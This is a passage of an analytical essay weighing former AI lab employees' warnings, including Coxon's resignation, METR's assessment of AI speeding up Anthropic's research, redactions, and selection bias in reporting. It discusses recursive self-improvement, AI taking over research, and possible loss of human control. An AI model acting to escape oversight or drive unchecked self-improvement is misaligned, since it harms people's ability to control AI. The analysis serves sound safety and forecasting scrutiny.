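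When Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he was objecting to the race itself, not reporting misconduct he had witnessed at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly says that Coxon called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but didn't call it fake.

### What current staff confirmed

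People who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon, which is unusual after a resignation like this. Nolan (2026) quotes two of them in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One is Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI act as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

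Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, said he was writing in a personal capacity. He agreed that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also gave first-hand evidence about the state of his own field when he said that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

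Neither man gave a date for any capability in the replies that the press quoted. Hubinger did give a period for his estimate of extinction risk, but his "the next decade" runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "the end of the decade" is about 2030. A reader who saw only "Jacob is correct here" would have missed this difference. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, though Hubinger said more than 10% and the risk may not be even.

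Hubinger's figure does imply a weak forecast about capability. He must think there is more than a 10% chance that AI able to kill everyone will exist by 2036. Someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could agree with him. Both he and Coxon said that current models pose no threat of extinction.

Hubinger and Marks mainly confirmed that Coxon had described their colleagues' beliefs accurately. If two bank employees confirm that most of their colleagues expect house prices to fall, that tells us about house prices only to the extent that bankers are good at predicting them. In the earlier example of a lab where belief in imminent automation was common, being certain that an employee held this belief raised a listener's probability that it was true only from 20% to 27%. More colleagues confirming that the employee held it would not raise that probability any further.

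The belief isn't based only on inside information, either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, the think tank where Kokotajlo once worked. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked about such a disaster caused by people losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. The second figure shouldn't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. Different people may have answered the two questions, but the mismatch is still a reason not to rely heavily on anyone's exact percentage, including Hubinger's.

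Marks's remark about seniority could matter more, because senior staff presumably know more about what is coming. If better information makes people more worried, the worry is probably partly justified. But people who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, so some of its most senior staff were worried before the company had built a model.

### The critics

Many of Coxon's critics questioned his motives. According to Hindustan Times, some AI supporters saw the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulations that would favour the biggest companies. They suspected that effective altruism, a philosophical movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded work on AI risk, was involved. Coxon said he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Some of them later promoted his thread. Their help may partly explain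 why so many people read it, but it doesn't affect whether his forecast is right.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, disputed the forecast. He admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Nvidia sells chips, and a slowdown would hurt its sales, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. Calling a prediction irresponsible is also a complaint about the harm it does, and an accurate prediction can frighten people just as much. Dario Amodei, who faced competitors and was preparing a share sale, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

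Other arguments against the end of 2027 are stronger than Huang's. Naam's figures on OpenAI's real research tasks, described earlier, suggest that AI is improving more slowly at the messy work of research than on tests. Even people who share Coxon's fears doubt that the date is as firm as it sounds. In November, after METR had published its assessment of Anthropic, thezvi accepted in *AI #194* a substantial risk of passing a point of no return in 2027, but argued that many people had moved their forecasts too far and told readers also to be ready "to get to 2029 while things look mostly normal".

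The same issue defended people like Coxon in advance, arguing that if 2027 was uneventful, critics would wrongly claim that this discredited everyone who had thought a catastrophe possible. It compared those people to Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in the 2016 presidential election when others were 99% sure that Hillary Clinton would win. If she had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility.

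That is a good defence of forecasters who state probabilities, but Coxon says only "could" in his interviews. An uneventful 2027 should count heavily against him if he meant 60%, but hardly at all if he meant 5%, as with Saunders. Because he gave no number, he and his critics can each choose in 2028 which he meant.

### Josh Engels and the moves to METR

Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in September, and a second DeepMind researcher resigned days later. Joe Benton had made a similar move in late August, from Anthropic's safety team. He later wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human, and that "we may not survive this". He was honest about his uncertainty in writing "may", but he gave no date and named no particular ability that an AI would have.

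Joining METR shows that a person takes the question of what AI can do seriously, but listeners need a dated statement before they can infer anything about timing. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2040 could both think it's important to measure what models can do.

Engels's move to METR may make his later statements more valuable. A researcher at Google DeepMind knows that company's models best, while METR evaluates models from several companies, so a forecast from Engels should deserve more weight after a year at METR than on the day he left Google. METR also publishes its measurements, so outsiders could compare his predictions with its results. He would still have an incentive to overstate what AI can do, because an organisation that tests for dangerous capabilities gets more attention when it finds some.

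Counting Coxon, four people left in little more than a month, but their departures are probably not four independent pieces of evidence. Two of the four, Coxon and Benton, had known each other since school, when they were on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Coxon had also noticed when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI. After Coxon's thread drew a very large audience, anyone already thinking of leaving had a reason to do it then, and reporters had a reason to cover the departure.

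Readers don't hear about most of the people who leave. Suppose the frontier labs employ 15,000 people and 1% of them leave in an ordinary month. That would be 150 departures, of which four would be less than 3%. Some of the other 146 may have been equally alarmed and kept quiet. Others may have left for more money or to live nearer their parents, and nobody would have interviewed them about the dangers of AI.

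People who stayed may be a better guide to opinion inside the labs. According to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees signed a letter in July calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than quitting a job, and people can want these tools without predicting when they will be needed. But the number of signatures shows that the people who quit aren't the only ones worried.

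### Reports of what insiders think

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about the effects of technology, has reported that lab staff expect AI to be building itself within three to 12 months. Coxon made a similar kind of claim when he told WIRED of a consensus that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". He added that phrases like this came word for word from his colleagues at Anthropic.

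Coxon's report deserves more weight than Harris's because Coxon named the company and had worked with the people he quoted. They could have contradicted him in public, but the two senior colleagues who replied supported much of his account. Harris was outside the labs and relied on what staff told him. His listeners can't question those staff or easily find out how many others told him something different.

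A forecast repeated second-hand also tends to lose details such as its date and how the speaker defined the event. NDTV notes that part of the AI industry thinks self-improvement has already arrived, while others put it about a year away. The two groups may have the same systems in mind but define self-improvement differently. If an employee said "within a year" in March and somebody repeats it in September without the date, the new listener will expect the event six months later than the speaker did.

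The choice of whom to quote can remove most of the value of insiders' opinions, even if everybody is honest. Suppose 60% of a lab's staff would expect AI to build itself within a year if this were about to happen, and 20% would expect it if it weren't. If an employee picked at random expects it, that is good evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3, which would raise a listener's estimate of the probability from 20% to 43%.

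Now suppose that a campaigner talks to ten employees and passes on the most striking thing he hears. If the event is near, at least one of the ten will almost certainly predict it. If it isn't, the chance that at least one will is still 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The ratio of these two probabilities falls to about 1.1, so even an accurate quote from a real employee should raise the listener's estimate only from 20% to 22%.

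A count of staff opinion avoids much of this problem. In *AI #191*, thezvi reported that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. thezvi found this absurdly low and agreed with a commentator known as Roon that it should have been over 95%. The question differs from Coxon's, but the figure shows how many people inside the company disagree, which his "consensus" leaves out.

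## What METR found inside Anthropic, and how staff impressions compared

Staff opinion shows only what staff believe, so finding out whether AI is speeding up a lab's research requires comparing how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved before. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's staff had guessed that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive.

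### What METR could see

METR's team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews with staff. They also studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and estimates of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become. The two Anthropic researchers METR thought knew most about measuring how much Anthropic's progress had sped up met the team often and did some of the analysis.

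*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR never tried Anthropic's unreleased models and didn't ask to. But METR did see the models' scores, which changed the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR knew when most employees could start using each one, so it could put them on the same timeline as Anthropic's released models.

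Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that, without those three models, someone could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document released with the model, gave a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR included the newer models. Here, current employees knew something about the pace of progress that outsiders could not have learned from the products on sale.

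### From benchmark scores to a speed-up

METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, to compare how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A speed-up of 1.9 times would mean, for example, that scores rising by 10 points a year before that date have risen by 19 points a year since. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

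METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the speed-up. As Brinsa explains, this allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for ability having no natural unit. Suppose a lab's best model scored 100 in 2024, 110 in 2025 and 129 in 2026. Progress seems to have sped up 1.9 times. But if the tasks that separate a 110 from a 129 are closer in difficulty than the index implies, the second gain may be worth only 11 points, which makes the speed-up 1.1. When METR varied its analysis, including its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so METR couldn't simply reject those that gave low estimates.

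The figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading instead.

METR's headline estimate of "around twice" is a judgement based on the index, the interviews and evidence that METR couldn't publish. Its range of 1.3 to 3 times is also the team's judgement, not a calculated confidence interval, though some summaries present it as one. Not everyone on the team agreed with the headline estimate.

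The estimate also depends heavily on the earlier period. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would look like acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work. METR also allowed that the true acceleration could be higher than its estimate because of further automation of research.

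### How much of it AI caused

A lab can speed up because it buys chips faster, hires better people or finds a good idea, even if its models do no research. METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but it could not rule out the others. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain.

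If a company's rate of progress doubles and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI therefore makes it 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. Kokotajlo and his colleagues used this figure in their November forecast. (The Haiku 5.5 system card also gives 1.7, but this is a coincidence, because its figure is the whole speed-up from all causes.) If AI supplies only half of the increase, the result falls to 2 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.3. Starting from the all-developer figure of 1.4 and keeping AI's share at 80% also gives about 1.3.

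AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but METR's figure of 1.7 for its size is an estimate rather than a measurement, because it depends a lot on a percentage that METR reached by judgement.

### Twelve times as productive

The staff's much larger figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack. In October, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

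A person can be right about this and still work at a company that has sped up far less. Suppose one round of research takes 20 working days. Researchers spend eight of them writing code and setting up experiments, eight waiting for training runs to finish, and four interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding and setup 12 times as fast, that part takes two-thirds of a day. The whole round still takes 12⅔ days, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did the coding and setup instantly, the round would take 12 days and the speed-up would be 1.67. To get much further, the company needs faster training runs or quicker decisions. If AI made the coding and setup 12 times as fast and also halved the four days of thinking, the speed-up would reach about 1.9.

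A second reason is that people usually try their best ideas first, so the extra ideas they test with the time AI saves tend to be less valuable. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Suppose a researcher's best idea is worth 1, her second best ½, her third ⅓ and so on. Without AI she has time to test five, worth about 2.3 in total. With AI she tests 60, worth about 4.7. If somebody asked her how much more work she was doing, she could truthfully answer "12 times", although the total value of her experiments had only about doubled.

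An average is also easy to distort. If nine people vote for 3 and one enthusiast votes for 93, the average is 12.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them, and one person's productivity isn't the same measure as the company's speed. It found the interviews and surveys consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, and the examples above show how 12 and 2 could both be true. But the same answers would also fit a speed-up of 1.3 or 3, so they hardly help to choose between those figures.

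Counting code has similar problems to asking people, though it seems more objective. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the figure still implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce, if the new code was as good as the old and no wordier.

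One standard economic model shows roughly how such a calculation works. It multiplies research output by the gain in coding raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is half the work, an eightfold gain multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If coding is a third of the work, the same gain multiplies output by the cube root of 8, or 2. In a stricter model, where coding is half the work and the other half is a hard bottleneck, researchers can't use more than twice as much code, however quickly AI writes it, so most of the extra code from an eightfold increase would be worth little. One person who discussed Kwa's argument online described something like this, saying that they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Kwa stressed that the conclusion was his own opinion, that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked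 the mathematics but no second human had.

| Figure for Anthropic | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Staff's average guess at their own productivity gain from the best internal model, October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code per person per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2021 to 2024 |
| About 2 times | METR's judgement of how much faster the models are improving on well-specified tasks |
| 1.9 times | Growth in the benchmark index since October 2025, against the earlier rate |
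| About 1.7 times | The part of METR's estimate due to AI, if AI caused 80% of the acceleration |

A departing employee could honestly quote any of these numbers as "how much AI is speeding us up", so a listener should ask what sped up and what period it is being compared with.

### The record of such impressions

METR has good reason to distrust people's sense of their own speed. Between February and June 2025, it ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had cut the time they took by about 20%.

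The trial bears on how far to trust staff impressions of their own speed, but it doesn't show that AI slows Anthropic's staff down, because AI coding tools have improved enormously since then. METR has not managed to repeat the trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. METR concluded that the data were too unreliable to show how AI now affects developers' speed.

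The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI halves the time five developers need and does nothing for another five, so the average saving is 25%. If four of the five who benefit refuse to join, the average among the remaining six is only about 8%. Turning down money to keep using AI shows that developers believe in the tool, but it doesn't prove that AI now saves time, because the developers in the first trial believed in it too.

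In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey in arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey gave little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons. It has therefore discounted staff surveys both when they were reassuring and when they were dramatic, which makes it harder to accuse METR of picking the evidence it likes.

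A month after that report, Anthropic surveyed 130 staff, whose median estimate was that AI made them four times as productive. The company thought the true figure was lower, according to The Decoder. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it. It urged Anthropic either to say plainly that the survey meant little or to publish its own considered estimate. These requests were fair, because people are likely to remember a striking number even when the company that publishes it warns them not to believe it.

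The reported gains rose from 4 in March to about 6 for Mythos 5 and 12 in October. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, the trend is real even though the level is wrong. But the March figure is a median from a survey and the October figure is an average from an emoji poll, so even the trend is uncertain.

### What Anthropic held back

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. By agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only where Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

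Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would worsen the risks by giving other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious argument, since someone worried about the pace of AI shouldn't publish ways to increase it, but it is also convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Kelsey Piper, the reporter who had revealed OpenAI's exit agreements, suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

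METR is in much the same position as a former employee bound by confidentiality, because it has seen the evidence but can share only its conclusions. It is a more reliable source than most former employees, though, because several people examined the data over months, and METR controlled its own methods and disclosed its conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admitted that it might lose future access if it criticised the redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. Its team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

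Anthropic also decided what METR could examine. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so outsiders can't infer much about what the check would have found.

Anthropic's public account had been more cautious than its private one. In its August risk report, it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in the models. METR also saw the private version of the report, in which, by Brinsa's account, the central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of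 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally compatible with 1.97, but few readers would have guessed a number that close to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

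Anthropic played down its progress in public a few months before a share sale, although people often assume that AI companies exaggerate theirs. Someone who left Anthropic that August and said that research was going twice as fast would have contradicted the official report. A sensible listener might have believed the report, but the former employee would have been closer to METR's later estimate.

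### Reactions and contrary evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing a study by her colleagues, thought that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed to the gap between public and internal models. He added that labs can do more even with the same model, because they run it with, by his rough estimate, 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. This is a good reason for outsiders to be cautious about judging what labs can do.

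Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. If that trend held, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But a lab presumably hands over the easiest tasks first. If the last tenth of the work consists of choosing a research direction and noticing when a result is wrong, it could take longer to automate than the other nine-tenths combined.

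The best contrary evidence is Naam's figures, described earlier, on OpenAI's slow progress at real research tasks. They don't directly contradict METR's figures, because OpenAI and Anthropic may have sped up by different amounts. But METR's index consists of well-specified tasks, which Naam thinks overstate progress. If both sets of figures are right, AI may be improving twice as fast as before on tests, but not as fast at research. METR itself says the link between its benchmark figures and wider ability is uncertain.

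Sceptics can also accept every number in METR's assessment and still deny that it leads to an intelligence explosion. The question is whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July METR post about a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research.

A doubling in speed doesn't settle whether progress will keep accelerating. Suppose each unit of progress improves AI's research ability enough for the lab to make another half unit. That half unit leads to another quarter, the quarter to an eighth, and so on. The total is two units, so the lab moves twice as fast as it would without AI and stays at that speed. If each unit led to more than one further unit, the total would keep growing until the lab ran out of chips, data or ideas. A lab at the start of that second process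 could also show a doubling, so one measurement can't distinguish the two. Several more years of measurements could, but the answer might be obvious by then.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant ones in the next 12 months. Its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. Readers have to rely on METR more here than in any other part of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

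### Which claims the findings support

The assessment supports people who said that AI was already making AI research much faster. In 2024, when many people would have thought it absurd, Leopold Aschenbrenner's slower scenario had AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026/27. The figure of about 1.7 at Anthropic falls inside that range. Jimmy Ba's claim that self-improvement loops would go live within a year, if read loosely, also looks more plausible than it did.

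Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense gets much less support. Staff told METR that AI was helping people do research but not yet doing the important parts alone. METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. Researchers did describe "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon, but outsiders can't judge how strong these hints are.

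AI research could also keep speeding up for a long time without AI ever doing all of it. Anthropic wrote in June, as quoted by The Decoder, that it was "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods could take Claude beyond the incremental work it already does well. But most progress between major breakthroughs is incremental, so a lab could get much faster by having AI do more of that work while people still decide what is worth trying.

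Jacob Coxon's warning that dangerous AI could exist by the end of 2027 depends on several things happening in sequence. METR's findings make it more likely that research at Anthropic will speed up a great deal, which is the first step. They provide little evidence that the company will take people out of the research process by then, and none that people would lose control of the AI if it did.

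## How the cases compare, with each other and with outside forecasters

Nine former employees have made claims about AI's future definite enough to compare. Mrinank Sharma, Josh Engels and Joe Benton also left labs, but they gave no date for any capability.

| Claimant and main claim | Inside access when he spoke | Interests for and against the claim | Cost to him | Can others test it? | Result by late 2026 |
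|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: AGI by 2027 | OpenAI, two months old | For: the investment firm he was starting | None by choice, since OpenAI fired him | Mostly, through many dated steps | Technical steps mostly met, AGI open |
| Kokotajlo: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | OpenAI, two and a half years old | For: he wants a slowdown. Against: he has a record to protect | Risked nearly $2 million in shares but seems to have kept them | Yes for the steps, hard for the final one | Events ran at 65% to 75% of the pace in AI 2027; main claim open |
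| Saunders: AGI "plausible" in as little as three years | OpenAI, seven months old | For: he wanted regulation. Against: the oath | His job | Barely, at odds of about 10% | Due September 2027 |
| Ba: self-improvement loops within 12 months | xAI, current | For: perhaps a founder's stake before a share sale | None that he mentioned | Only once somebody defines "loops" | Met on a loose reading, not on a strict one |
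| Hinton: AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | Google, just ended | For: he wants governments to act. Against: his investment in Cohere | His posts at Google | Not before 2028 | Open; his 2016 radiology forecast failed |
| LeCun: language models are a dead end | Meta, current for most of his claims | For: his new company. Against: Meta's spending on language models | None known | Yes | Two claims failed, one looks wrong, one has held, one is open |
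| Sutskever: AI that learns like a person in 5 to 20 years | OpenAI, 18 months old; his own company, current | For: his company's investors | A leading job at OpenAI | Not before 2030 | Open |
| Karpathy: employee-like agents in about ten years | OpenAI, 20 months old | Little either way in 2025 | None | Partly | Coding agents improved much sooner; the rest is open |
| Coxon: dangerous AI possible by the end of 2027 | Anthropic, two months old or less | For: he wants a slowdown. Against: a slowdown would hurt his OpenAI shares | Anthropic shares, two months before vesting | Barely, since he gave no probability | Due end of 2027 |

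Ba, Coxon, Aschenbrenner and LeCun all spoke while they worked at a lab or within a few months of leaving one. Ba's and Coxon's claims are among the hardest to test. Aschenbrenner's and LeCun's are among the easiest, but both argued mainly from public information, as Kokotajlo did, so their results can't show whether recent access to inside information improves a forecast.

We also can't tell whether people who sacrifice more make better forecasts. Coxon, Saunders, Hinton and Kokotajlo all gave up or risked something, but only Kokotajlo has published enough dated forecasts to judge.

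These forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Hinton was too early about radiologists, and Kokotajlo's scenario had AI progressing faster than it did. But LeCun underestimated language models, and Karpathy underestimated coding agents. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that he inferred three months later from METR's findings. Automatically adding a few years to every date from a former employee would have made some of these forecasts less accurate.

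### Are the warnings marketing?

Many people suspect that companies warn about AI to sell it. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026), called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" for technology leaders. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* adapts an older argument that critics helped Facebook by claiming that ads on Facebook had decided elections, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. In the same way, a machine that might become superintelligent appeals to investors and future employees.

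The objection has some force against executives. A chief executive who is about to sell shares gains if investors believe his product will soon do everybody's job, even if he presents this as a warning. But companies with dangerous products don't usually advertise the danger. A reader commenting on Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post that accuses the companies of "doom trolling", pointed out that the fossil fuel industry concealed the harm it did. Advertising harm invites regulation, so a company would have to expect to gain more from the excitement than it loses from new rules. A few months before its planned share sale, Anthropic also published a report that understated how much AI was speeding up its research, which is the opposite of what the objection would lead us to expect.

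People who dismiss warnings as marketing may also have a financial interest. Fortune (2026) reported that David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" and "unhelpful marketing". His firm invests in AI companies, which will do better if voters aren't frightened of them.

Former employees who keep their shares profit if the company's value rises, but their motive is weaker than the executive's because one person's post will hardly affect the price. Mills notes that other researchers, particularly at Google, resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. They gave up less than Coxon did, but that doesn't mean they spoke out for financial gain.

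Coxon wrote in his thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He is easier to believe because he had given up his Anthropic shares. Forlini (2026) argued in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that giving up the shares protects him from the charge of making millions from Anthropic's share sale while telling others to stop.

The objection is most serious for former employees with a new fund, company, book or campaign. Techdirt is harshest on people whose alarm is "their product, their main career, and their source of income". Its examples are campaigners such as Tristan Harris, but a former employee who earns his living from his warnings is in a similar position. What he wants people to believe depends on what he sells. Aschenbrenner's fund needs investors to expect a great deal from AI soon, while LeCun's company needs them to doubt language models. Kokotajlo's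 group wants governments to slow AI down, which is easier if the danger seems close. LeCun and Sutskever have companies to finance and are among the more cautious, so a wish to sell something can't explain why so many former employees predict early dates.

LeCun and Karpathy also took their positions before they had anything to gain from them, and Kokotajlo went against his own interests in 2025 when he moved his forecast to a later date.

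Someone who makes a sacrifice to speak out may still be honestly mistaken, even though the sacrifice rules out some motives. Their sincere belief may even have come from marketing. Suppose a lab tells recruits that it is about to build the most important technology in history. People who find this ridiculous take other jobs. Those who join hear it every day for three years, and then a few become frightened, resign and repeat it in public. They believe it and may have given up a fortune to say it, but they first heard it as a recruiting pitch.

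### Who leaves, who speaks and who gets reported

Recruitment and resignation both affect which opinions the public hears. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI experts may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Lab staff are probably more optimistic still, since they chose to work there. Among staff who expect an intelligence explosion, those who are terrified of it probably have more reason to leave than those who look forward to it. Former employees may therefore be more alarmed than those who stay, without expecting faster progress.

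Most people who leave say nothing in public afterwards. Some have signed contracts that restrict them, some want to work in the industry again, and some think AI is progressing slowly and see no reason to announce it. Forlini criticised Coxon for offering no proof, but suggested that his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to come forward. It might, but if they offer as little detail as he did, readers will get more warnings without much more evidence.

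Reporters and social media users then decide which statements most people see. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, September 2026) compared the audiences for three resignation posts. Coxon's had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about 1 million in its first two days. Lichtenberg thought timing explained the difference better than the posts' arguments did. Americans had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September far more of them were ready to hear bad news about AI.

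Lichtenberg also described what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more and more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so the 100 million views are no reason to believe Coxon more or less than Sharma.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people leave the frontier labs and how many of them say anything about AI's future. Lichtenberg comes closest, counting at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements since 2023. He doesn't mention Kokotajlo or Saunders, and he gives no total for departures, so we can't use his count to work out what share of the people who left were alarmed.

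An invented example shows why the total matters. Suppose that 1,000 researchers leave the labs and 100 of them expect AI to automate research soon. Twenty of the 100 speak out, and reporters cover ten of them. Of the other 900, 18 publish their doubts, and a reporter covers one. Readers hear from ten former employees who expect automation soon and one who doesn't, so they may conclude that about nine in ten expect it, when the true share is one in ten.

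If 600 of the 1,000 had expected automation, the same rates would have produced 60 reports from believers and probably none from doubters. Almost everyone in the news would have seemed to agree in either case. There would have been more than five times as many reports, but readers can't interpret that number without knowing how many people left.

### Ten witnesses who know one another

Many of the people who do speak out share friends, online forums and ways of thinking about progress. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about AI as a small world. Ajeya Cotra of METR, for instance, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Hinton was the doctoral supervisor of both Ba and Sutskever. Kokotajlo and Saunders worked at the same company and signed the same open letter.

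People in the same circle often change their minds together. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, in 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic all moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs to earlier dates. They were probably reacting sensibly to the same evidence, but if that evidence was misleading, they all made the same mistake.

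A formula from statistics gives the number of independent witnesses that a group of connected ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

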